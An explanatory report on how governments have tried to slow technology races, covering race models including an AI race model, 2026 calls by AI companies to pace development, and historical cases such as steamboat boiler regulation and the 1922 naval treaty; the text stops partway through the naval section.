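# How governments have tried to slow technology races, and what command economies show about central allocation

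## What a technology race is, and why its history is being studied

A technology race is a contest in which two or more firms or states work toward the same technical goal and expect a large reward for reaching it first. The reward may be a patent, a market or a military advantage. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, at first as races for patents. Racing often benefits the public, which gets new technology sooner and at a lower price. But it can also press rivals to save time by cutting safety or caution, because each fears that another will get there first. This pressure is usually called "race dynamics". Rivals may give in to it even if all of them would prefer a slower, more careful contest.

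Governments have responded to technology races in two broad ways. Some allowed the competition to continue but restricted it, such as with a safety standard, which is a voluntary or legal requirement that a product or activity must meet to count as acceptably safe. Others replaced the competition with a central authority. Under central allocation, that authority assigns materials, labour or equipment that would otherwise be allocated through prices and contracts. In a command economy, the state also owns most enterprises and directs their output and supplies by plan.

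### A race between two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure arises. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. A careful product fails disastrously 5% of the time and a hasty one 30%, and a disaster destroys the prize. If both firms make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The loser gets nothing.

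If both firms are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If only one is hasty, it can expect 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, and its careful rival can expect 0.2 × 0.95 × 100 = 19. If both are hasty, each can expect 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35.

| Expected payoff to a firm | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Firm is hasty | 56 | 35 |

A firm does better by being hasty whether its rival is careful or hasty. Both firms therefore choose haste, and each ends up with 35 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if both had been careful, while the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 30%. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Haste gains a firm 8.5 against a careful rival and 16 against a hasty one, so in this example the fear of being left behind is nearly twice as strong a motive as the hope of getting ahead. The table leaves out the harm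 a real disaster would do to people with no stake in the prize. Because of that harm, a government may want more care than the two firms would choose even under a binding agreement.

Now suppose that the state catches every hasty firm and fines it 10. Against a careful rival, haste then yields 46 and care yields 47.5, so two careful firms have no reason to change. But two firms that start out hasty will stay hasty, because against a hasty rival, haste still yields 25 and care only 19. With a fine of 10, care has the higher expected payoff only if a firm is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful. With a fine above 16, care yields more whatever the rival does.

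All of that assumes that hasty firms are always caught. Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to a limit or rule, is rarely that reliable. If inspectors catch a hasty firm half the time, a fine of 10 costs it 5 on average, and haste is again the better choice in both columns. To get the same effects as before, the state has to double the fine, to more than 17 for mutual care to be stable and more than 32 for care to be the best choice whatever the other firm does. A fine of 32 is almost everything a firm can expect to earn in the hasty race.

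The table leaves out two further problems. One is displacement, in which competitors shift their efforts from what a rule limits to what it doesn't. For example, firms that can no longer skimp on testing a product may skimp on training its operators. The other is a coverage gap, a set of competitors or activities that a rule does not apply to. A third firm, in a country with no fine, can be hasty without penalty, so the two careful firms again face a hasty rival.

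### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The example assumes fixed values for how dangerous haste is and how much it helps. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each competitor choose how safe to be, and work out the levels of safety the competitors settle on. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI, but they note that it also applies to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

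There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins; at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters. When μ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners, and when it is near zero, cutting corners decides the race. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

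In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this gain of ε*se*/μ stands the added risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, and since each team wins one race in *n*, that cost is ε/*n*. Setting gain equal to cost gives

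*s* = μ / (*en*), with a ceiling of 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them, and rises when skill matters more.

Armstrong and his co-authors then add knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so that weak teams take the big risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's gap Δ over the second team matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, and complete safety once the gap reaches *e*. For μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

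| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk usually grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, roughly as one would guess. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Where skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, however, extra teams can lower the risk (at μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, it falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five), because only weak teams gamble and the best of five is seldom weak. Where skill counts for little and enmity is low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

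The teams in this model learn about capability, or how close each rival is to winning, while the inspector in the two-firm example checks conduct, or whether a firm is keeping to the rule. The model therefore doesn't show that inspection is harmful, but a real inspection may reveal both kinds of information. News that a rival is keeping to the rule should calm a race, while news that the rival is only a step behind may intensify it.

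Later theory also leaves the question open. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a contrary result by Fudenberg and Koh, also from 2026, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and his co-authors have each team choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes their work, study two firms that watch each other's progress and respond to it. It seems plausible that secrecy helps when nobody can react and hurts when a deal depends on noticing a breach, but the published models do not test this directly.

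A more basic dispute is whether real races are prisoner's dilemmas at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence implies one, but argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than its advocates think, that the dangers are greater, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. In the two-firm example, if a hasty product failed more than about 41% of the time, a firm with a careful rival would no longer gain by rushing. Above 62%, no firm would gain by rushing, whatever its rival did. Rivals facing risks that high need better information about the danger more than they need a fine.

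Models cannot show what the payoffs were in any actual race. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of competition in AI, uses theory because there was not yet enough data on an AI race, but historical records do exist for races to develop older technologies.

### From safety standards to command economies

Holden Karnofsky did a good deal to interest people who work on AI policy in that record. In May 2023 he offered to pay for case studies of standards that companies follow for the sake of social welfare, with funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He hoped that somebody would publish a good safety standard for AI, that companies would adopt it out of conviction or for their reputation, and that governments might later write it into law. This would also weaken race dynamics, since a company could hold back a dangerous product with less fear that a competitor would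 release one. He thought such a standard would be very hard to design from first principles, so he wanted to learn from industries that had already spent decades on the problem.

He asked who writes, revises and audits a standard, how much access the auditors get, and how companies game it. He also asked what compliance costs, what happens to a company that stops complying, whether the standard came before the harm or after it, and whether voluntary rules shaped later regulation. He wanted examples of failure as well as success. One failure he cited was credit ratings, where outside certifiers became important to the economy and then misjudged the risks they were meant to judge. His own short study of farm animal welfare suggested that the first draft of a standard may matter disproportionately, because later revisions tend to keep roughly the same level of ambition.

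Several dozen studies resulted. In June 2024 Karnofsky published a list of those he had permission to share, with about forty entries on subjects including laboratory biosafety, aviation, nuclear power, information security and bank capital rules. He had hoped to write up his reflections on the whole set, but published the list without them.

Karnofsky's request concerned standards, especially voluntary ones, and did not discuss command economies. Barnett and Scher (2025) made that link two years later at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, catalogues about 400 research questions. One is how a government that mostly leaves AI companies alone might still keep them from racing. The options they list include mandatory safety standards,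 government inspections, a cap on the number of firms, and central allocation of compute, the computing power that AI development needs. Citing Karnofsky's request, they call for a review of historical cases in which governments reduced race dynamics and improved safety standards, and add, "also look at lessons from command economies".

They do not explain the addition, but the options above it suggest a reason. A state that allocates computing power takes over a job that markets normally do, and planners have a long record of doing that job for steel, fuel and machines. Barnett and Scher favour building the capacity for an international halt to frontier AI development and consider the hands-off approach untenable.

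Karnofsky had been wary of government action. In February 2023, three months before his request, he wrote that governments are "stickier" than companies, meaning that they have a much harder time getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. He therefore preferred that they keep their options open. He also worried that governments tend to favor beating other countries over shared caution. If he is right about stickiness, judging a rule requires looking past its first years, because it may do harm later if it stays in place after the technology has changed.

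### The calls to slow AI in 2026

During 2026, AI companies and their employees began asking for limits. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They argued that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is almost the definition of race dynamics. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

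A voluntary accord at the White House followed on 29 September. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an article from the news site Axios, describes the companies' renewed appeals on 30 November. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government have the power to block training or release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Congress had passed no new law by then.

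Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic has to stay near the front to raise the industry's standards by example, which spurs the other laboratories to go faster.

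Governments have begun talks on AI, but none has agreed to slow down. In September the United States and China announced that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to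 advanced chips, and Trump told the other leaders at the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What to ask of each case

The history comes from nine episodes. Six are races that a state tried to restrain or make safer: steamboats in the United States, the naval competition after the First World War, American airlines, the nuclear arms race up to the two treaties of 1972, the race to make insulin by genetic engineering, and electric cars in China. The other three are cases of central allocation or command economies: American war production, the Soviet computer industry, and the Soviet reactor programme that led to Chernobyl.

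The same questions apply to every case. Who was racing, and for what? What did the state do, and how did anyone check compliance? Did the pace or safety of development change? Where did competitive effort go once the rule or plan was in place? What ended the arrangement, if it has ended? For the cases of central allocation, the first question has to be read more broadly, because the rivals may be ministries or factories competing for supplies and favour, or whole countries.

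These nine cases were chosen deliberately rather than at random. A search for instructive episodes favours races that were famous, left good records and involved dramatic state action, and it tends to miss races that slowed on their own and rules that worked without attracting attention. The share of successes among the nine is therefore a poor guide to how often such interventions succeed. A single well-documented case can still show that an outcome is possible, such as a limit that both sides kept or one that shifted the race elsewhere, and the conditions under which it happened. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the state had stayed out, so claims about what a rule caused depend on comparisons with earlier years, other countries or similar industries, and some of those comparisons are much better than others.

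## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1838 to 1852

The first federal safety regulation in the United States covered steamboat boilers and set a precedent for later transport regulation. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stricter one in 1852. In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian of technology John G. Burke argued that Americans at first trusted owners' self-interest to protect the public. In his account, mounting deaths and pressure from scientists and engineers weakened that trust and led to increasingly enlightened regulation. Another historian, Louis Hunter, estimated the death toll at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848.

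Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, dispute the first half of this account. They agree that the 1852 law reduced explosions, but find that travel on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s.

### Why boats hurried and boilers burst

Western steamboats were expensive and short-lived. Atack (1999), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History*, examined 46 boats that a census official listed at Louisville in 1850. They had cost between $6,000 and $56,000, and even the cheapest cost more than the capital of 85% of the country's manufacturing establishments. Accidents permanently ended the service of 25 of them, after less than 22 months on average. Owners had to recover their money quickly, and speed attracted customers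 on passenger routes. Between Louisville and Cincinnati, where freight made up only a fifth of revenue, a typical trip with stops took 11 to 12 hours. The record-holder, the *Telegraph No. 2*, made the trip in 6 hours 26 minutes without stopping.

The usual western engine ran on high-pressure steam from a row of up to seven boilers. Each was a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. The stress in such a wall equals the steam pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. At 110 pounds per square inch, the limit that Congress set in 1852, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Sound, cool iron can bear several times as much, but only the water inside keeps the iron cool. If the water level drops, the fire heats the exposed metal until it fails, perhaps at a pressure it held safely an hour earlier.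 The remaining water, far above its normal boiling point, then flashes into steam.

Hurry made low water in the boilers more likely. Captains kept steam up at landings to save the time of raising it again, but the main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did. Langlois and colleagues say this is why the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. Critics at the time most often blamed engineers. Their main complaint against captains was racing, which the three economists consider a debatable cause of explosions. Competition for passengers may have done more harm during stops than during races.

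Passengers could compare journey times, but they could not see the water level or a thinning plate. Atack notes that builders sacrificed substance for appearance. Many engineers had trained for as little as three months and understood little about steam. Owners had one strong reason to be careful, since an explosion could destroy their boats. Passenger deaths cost them much less, because few families sued and many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

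### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the resolution died because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers. A ban might have been a mistake, because a House committee report of 1832 showed that low-pressure boilers, common in the East, had injured more people up to then than high-pressure ones.

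The steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people. In response, the House told the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate, and he gave money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. From 1831 to 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments on steam and boilers, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

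The team's experiments contradicted two popular theories of boiler explosions. The first was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded, but the team showed that the water did not split. The second was that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam would flash into vapour and burst the shell, but the team found that the more water they injected, the further the pressure fell. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. This made it more credible that explosions had ordinary causes that an owner could do something about, such as weak iron, low water and steady overloading.

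The team also looked at gauge cocks, the small taps that engineers opened to check the water level. Burke, quoted in the online thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, says that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if kept free of sediment. However, glass that steam did not cloud became practical only around 1850.

The findings also reached people on the rivers slowly. The Institute published them in its journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued long abstracts in a report that had 10,000 copies printed, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding of boilers improved from about then.

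### The two laws compared

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded moments after it left a dock at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review Note on the history of regulation, recounts that the owners had built the boat for speed and that it held the record from Cincinnati to St. Louis. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster pushed the House to act.

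The 1838 Act required district judges to appoint inspectors when an owner or captain applied for an inspection. Nobody with an interest in making engines or boilers could serve, which was sensible but excluded many of the people who knew most about them. An inspector's whole income was the $5 fee the owner paid for each inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing his livelihood. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent, according to Langlois and colleagues.

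Under the 1852 Act, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local inspectors in each district, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

| Subject | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | District judges choose inspectors | Nine supervising inspectors oversee local hull and boiler inspectors |
| Payment | Owner pays $5 per inspection | Government pays |
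| Boiler inspection | Twice a year, with no criteria | Yearly hydrostatic test at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch |
| Boiler material | No standard | Iron plate stamped by quality |
| Boiler equipment | No detailed standard | Safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and adequate feed water |
| Lifesaving equipment | "Suitable" lifeboats and other gear | Set numbers of lifeboats and life preservers |
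| Engineers and pilots | No licence | Licence from the inspectors |
| Liability | An explosion counts as initial evidence of negligence | No such presumption |

In a hydrostatic test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps up the pressure, to 165 pounds for a boiler that will work at 110. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler leaks or splits without exploding. In an act of 1843, the U.S. Congress asked examiners whether hydrostatic pressure or some other method was the best way to test boilers. A bill before the next Congress would have required a hydrostatic test of at least thirty minutes and limited working pressure to half the test pressure, whereas the 1852 Act allowed two-thirds. An 1832 bill to prevent low water by forbidding boats to build up steam at a stop without an adequate water supply had failed.

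Western owners wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections and supported licensing engineers. Langlois and colleagues think the owners may have wanted to shift the cost of training, or to escape a prisoner's dilemma in which each owner gained by hiring a cheap, unqualified engineer. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption of negligence, though it had led to few lawsuits.

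### Did the laws reduce explosions?

The best figures come from David Denault, who wrote the 1994 paper with two others and checked newspaper and government reports against steamboat directories. He combined these figures with estimates of person-miles (one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile). Multiplying the paper's yearly rates by its mileage gives the numbers of explosions and deaths, so the years can be pooled.

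| Years | Law in force | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | None | 3.4 | 18 | 37.9 | 196 |
| 1831–37 | None | 7.0 | 65 | 20.4 | 189 |
| 1839–45 | Act of 1838 | 8.7 | 64 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | Act of 1838 | 12.9 | 158 | 8.2 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | Act of 1852 | 5.9 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 |

The table leaves out 1838, when the first law passed, and 1830, the deadliest year per mile. The paper gives the same mileage for 1830 as for 1828, probably by mistake. In the years just before the 1852 law, a traveller's chance of dying in a boiler explosion on a thousand-mile journey was about 1 in 10,000. Afterwards it was about 1 in 36,000.

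The explosion rate nearly halved in the decade before the 1838 law and halved again after it, and Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the law. They attribute the long decline to better machinery and management. For example, more boats had a single owner by 1860, and a sole owner gains more from supervising the crew than one of five partners does.

They describe safety as improving steadily, which fits the whole period better than the last years before the second law. By then the industry was no longer making much progress on its own. The explosion rate fell only from 10.4 in 1839–45 to 8.2 in 1846–52, and the death rate rose by about 30%.

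Explosions and deaths on western boats fell sharply after the 1852 law took effect in January 1853, from 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852 to 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. Contemporaries still disagreed about the law's effect. *The New Steamboat Law*, in Scientific American, contrasted the law's first seven months with the same months of 1852, when there were more than 500 deaths. *Steamboat Accidents*, in the same magazine, pointed out that accidents had continued. The *New World* had burst a flue and killed seven people with one of the country's most cautious engineers in charge.

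Langlois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to separate the law's effect from the trend over time, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. Their estimate implies about 65% fewer explosions per mile than the trend alone would have produced. They also projected the pre-law pattern forward, which implies about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the actual 47. The gap shrank each year from 1856 on because the projected rate kept falling, so the law may mostly have made improvements happen sooner.

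Several useful devices spread at about the same time, which makes it harder to judge how much of the drop in explosions the law caused. The most important was the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat was stopped. Boats were also getting glass gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads. If these devices had caused the drop on their own, explosions should have started falling before 1853, but the regression shows no significant break when the date is moved to 1848 or 1850. Most likely, the law made reluctant owners install equipment that careful ones already had, and the tests found boilers too weak to use. The regression cannot show which clause prevented the most explosions.

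The statistics have weaknesses. The paper is a first draft, and one of its tests for a change after 1852 contains an arithmetic error, though the corrected result (about 3.9 rather than 5.31) still exceeds the 2.71 threshold for significance. The paper also has only eight years of data under the new law and no comparison group. The natural one would be boats without passengers, which stayed under the old inspection system for many years. The paper also suggests that federal research may have mattered more than regulation, but the regression includes no measure of research.

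Another possible explanation is that the rivers became safer. In *Troubled Waters* (2007), Paskoff uses records of more than 1,200 wrecks to argue that federal river improvements lowered the rate at which steamboats were lost, even as traffic grew. Sandbars, rocks and snags (sunken trees) caused most disasters. According to Atack, about 40% of the boats built before 1849 were lost, mostly to snags. Paskoff's argument is a good reason not to credit the 1852 law with all of the improvement in steamboat safety, but it does not explain why boilers stopped bursting, since clearing snags did not make boilers safer. If anything, boats that escaped the snags stayed in service longer, with older boilers.

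The death counts are rough. For the *St. James*, which exploded in July 1852, US Deadly Events lists sources that give 38 to 50 dead. For the eight months before the 1852 Act, the reference article *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives seven explosions and more than 700 deaths, about three times Denault's total for the western rivers in the whole year. The larger figure covers the whole country and may include fires and collisions. The mileage is also an estimate. Errors in these figures could explain small differences between years, but not the whole of a fall of around 70% in the explosion rate.

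### Exempt boats and the *Sultana*

The U.S. Congress exempted many kinds of vessel from the 1852 Act: ferries, tugs, towing boats, canal steamers of up to 150 tons, foreign vessels and the government's own ships. Many of these carried few passengers, but their boilers could still kill crews and people nearby, and ferries carried the public every day.

The worst disaster, however, happened on a boat that the law covered. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers newly released from Confederate prison camps. An estimated 1,700 or more died. The boat was grossly overloaded and was running with a badly repaired boiler in breach of the 1852 Act. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* blames corruption and lax, fragmented enforcement.

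Denault's series ends in 1860, so it excludes the 1865 explosion of the *Sultana*, which killed about three times as many people as all the western boiler explosions from 1853 to 1860 combined. Adding the *Sultana* deaths to that period would raise its death rate from 28 to about 110 per billion person-miles, slightly above the rate before the law. This calculation overstates the rate because it adds no mileage for 1861 to 1865. But it shows how much a single disaster can change a death rate, and why the number of explosions is a better measure of what inspection achieved.

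Soon afterwards, an act of Congress raised the pressure cap from the 110 pounds per square inch set in 1852 to 150, and required extra safety valves that inspectors secured against tampering by the crew. A broader law in 1871 created a central Steamboat Inspection Service under a supervising inspector-general and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. It also closed most of the coverage gap. As codified in *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, the law applied to nearly all steam vessels on waters open to general navigation, except public and foreign ships and some canal boats.

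### What legal scholars draw from the case for AI

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* uses this history to criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Like the 1838 Act, it left important technical details to officials. It also applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As computing became cheaper, more models of that size would have fallen below the cost limit and been exempt. The paper recommends precise rules, a central regulator with technical expertise, and control over how people use a technology as well as how they build it.

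The steamboat record supports the call for precision fairly well, since the vague law had no measurable effect and the detailed one did. The evidence for a central regulator is weaker, because the Note treats the lack of later need for major reform as a sign that the 1871 Act worked but gives no accident rates for the years after it. The Note also lists the 1852 Act among laws that failed to prevent harm, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in explosions.

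The Note gives two examples concerning the control of use. The *Sultana*'s overcrowding is a good one, and the other is racing. The Note argues that Congress in effect created a "steamboat Formula One" because the 1852 Act regulated boilers but did not ban races. This would be a case of displacement, but the Note offers no figures on how often boats raced before or after the law. Even if captains raced as much as before, there were far fewer explosions.

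Precise rules also require something that can be measured. A hydrostatic test shows directly whether a boiler can hold its working pressure. AI has no equally simple test, and the Note cites research showing that even basic properties of a neural network can be extremely hard to verify. Congress had a similar difficulty with boilers and was still asking examiners which test to use five years after the first law.

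## The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

Congress could order steamboat owners to accept inspection, but rival navies had no authority above them, so they had to agree on limits and check compliance themselves. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns, and lasted until the end of 1936.

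### Three building programmes

The American programme of 1916 included 16 capital ships. In autumn 1921, 15 of them were still under construction and were between about 4% and 86% finished, as the historian Thomas Buckley writes in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain had four very large ships under way to keep its position. If all three powers had finished, the ratio of American to British to Japanese capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been about 10 to 11 to 9, so none would have had a decisive lead despite the spending.

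Money for warships was already short. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921 (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*), and its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet he had planned. In 1919 the British government had told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The United States was richer, but Congress seemed unlikely to vote enough money even to finish the ships under construction. Buckley writes that no historian had worked out how much the United States saved by cancelling ships, because a proper total would have to include crews, repairs, closed shipyards and the price of later replacements.

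Britain and Germany had tried to slow an earlier battleship race and failed. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks. Germany would slow its shipbuilding only if Britain promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain feared that this would leave France exposed, and offered only to take no part in an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany expanded its naval programme again that year. In 1921, by contrast, the two largest navies belonged to countries that did not expect to fight each other, and all three governments in the race had reasons to spend less.

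### The terms of the treaty

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that building stop at once. He argued in his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), that regulating the competition would not work because "one program inevitably leads to another". He offered to scrap 30 American ships, which The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* listed as 15 new ones of 618,000 tons and 15 older ones of 227,740 tons. The Tampa Times reported that his proposal would scrap 66 ships across the three powers, totalling 1,878,043 tons. The offer was immediately popular and surprised the admirals, so they had little chance to organise against it.

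The treaty fixed a total tonnage for each navy, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the three largest. The figures below come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

| Power | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling once replacement began | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
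| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The navies were to reach the 5:5:3 ratio gradually. Britain began with 16% more tonnage than the United States. The treaty let the Americans finish two ships in exchange for scrapping two old ones, and let the British build two in exchange for scrapping four. These exchanges would leave Britain with 6% more tonnage than the United States, and Japan with 57% of the American total. Britain and the United States were not due to reach full equality until 1942, which many angry American senators later overlooked.

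No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore over 16 inches. For ten years from November 1921, no power could lay down a capital ship, apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. After that, a power could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

The treaty took effect in August 1923 and set strict rules for scrapping ships. Within six months of that date, each navy had to strip the condemned ships of their guns, ammunition, torpedoes, fire-control instruments and radios, along with either their side armour and conning tower or their engines. Within eighteen months of that date, it had to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets, though each power could keep only one target ship at a time. These steps were hard to fake and even harder to reverse. In November 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington*, which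 had been launched only two months before the conference.

The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines or Guam, though it could in Hawaii. Britain accepted a freeze in Hong Kong, and Japan in Formosa and several island chains. Japan consented to the ratio partly in return for these limits.

### Japan's minimum and the American codebreakers

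Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength. The historian Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer that its planners thought a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defenders. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than the Japanese at a ratio of 10 to 7, slightly too weak to attack, but 67% stronger at 10 to 6. Japanese intelligence reported that American planners used much the same threshold, which made the two navies' demands incompatible. The freeze on bases helped to reconcile these demands, because without a major dockyard west of Hawaii, an American fleet would be weaker in Japanese waters than its tonnage suggested.

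When the Americans refused to change their position, Katō, who led the Japanese delegation, asked senior naval officials at home what to do. They replied that both the 70% ratio and an agreement were essential. If the conference failed, they expected a much fiercer building race, which Japan could not win, so they accepted the lower ratio.

The Cipher Bureau, a secret American codebreaking office in New York disguised as a firm that compiled commercial codes, had solved the cipher that the Japanese delegates used. Its staff, led by the former State Department code clerk Herbert Yardley, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army. They learned that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were demanding (Nedved 2023), so Hughes could hold out for 10 to 6 with little fear of wrecking the conference.

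It is hard to tell how much the decrypts mattered. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the US National Security Agency, rates their importance as mixed. Some exposed disagreements in Tokyo during the talks, and others arrived after newspapers had printed the news. Japan gave way mainly because it feared a race against American shipyards, but without the decrypts Hughes might well have settled for a ratio between 6 and 7.

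### Checking ships without inspectors

The treaty provided no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and completed the ship. It also had to report the ship's weight, length, beam (width) and draft (depth below the waterline).

This was probably enough for counting battleships, which took years to build in large yards where foreign naval attachés, journalists and thousands of shipyard workers could see them. Weight was much harder to check. Suppose a cruiser's hull is 600 feet long, 60 feet wide and 20 feet deep below the waterline, and fills half a box of that size. It displaces 360,000 cubic feet of seawater, and since 35 cubic feet weigh one ton, the ship weighs about 10,300 tons. If it sits one foot deeper than its owner declared, it weighs roughly 700 tons more.

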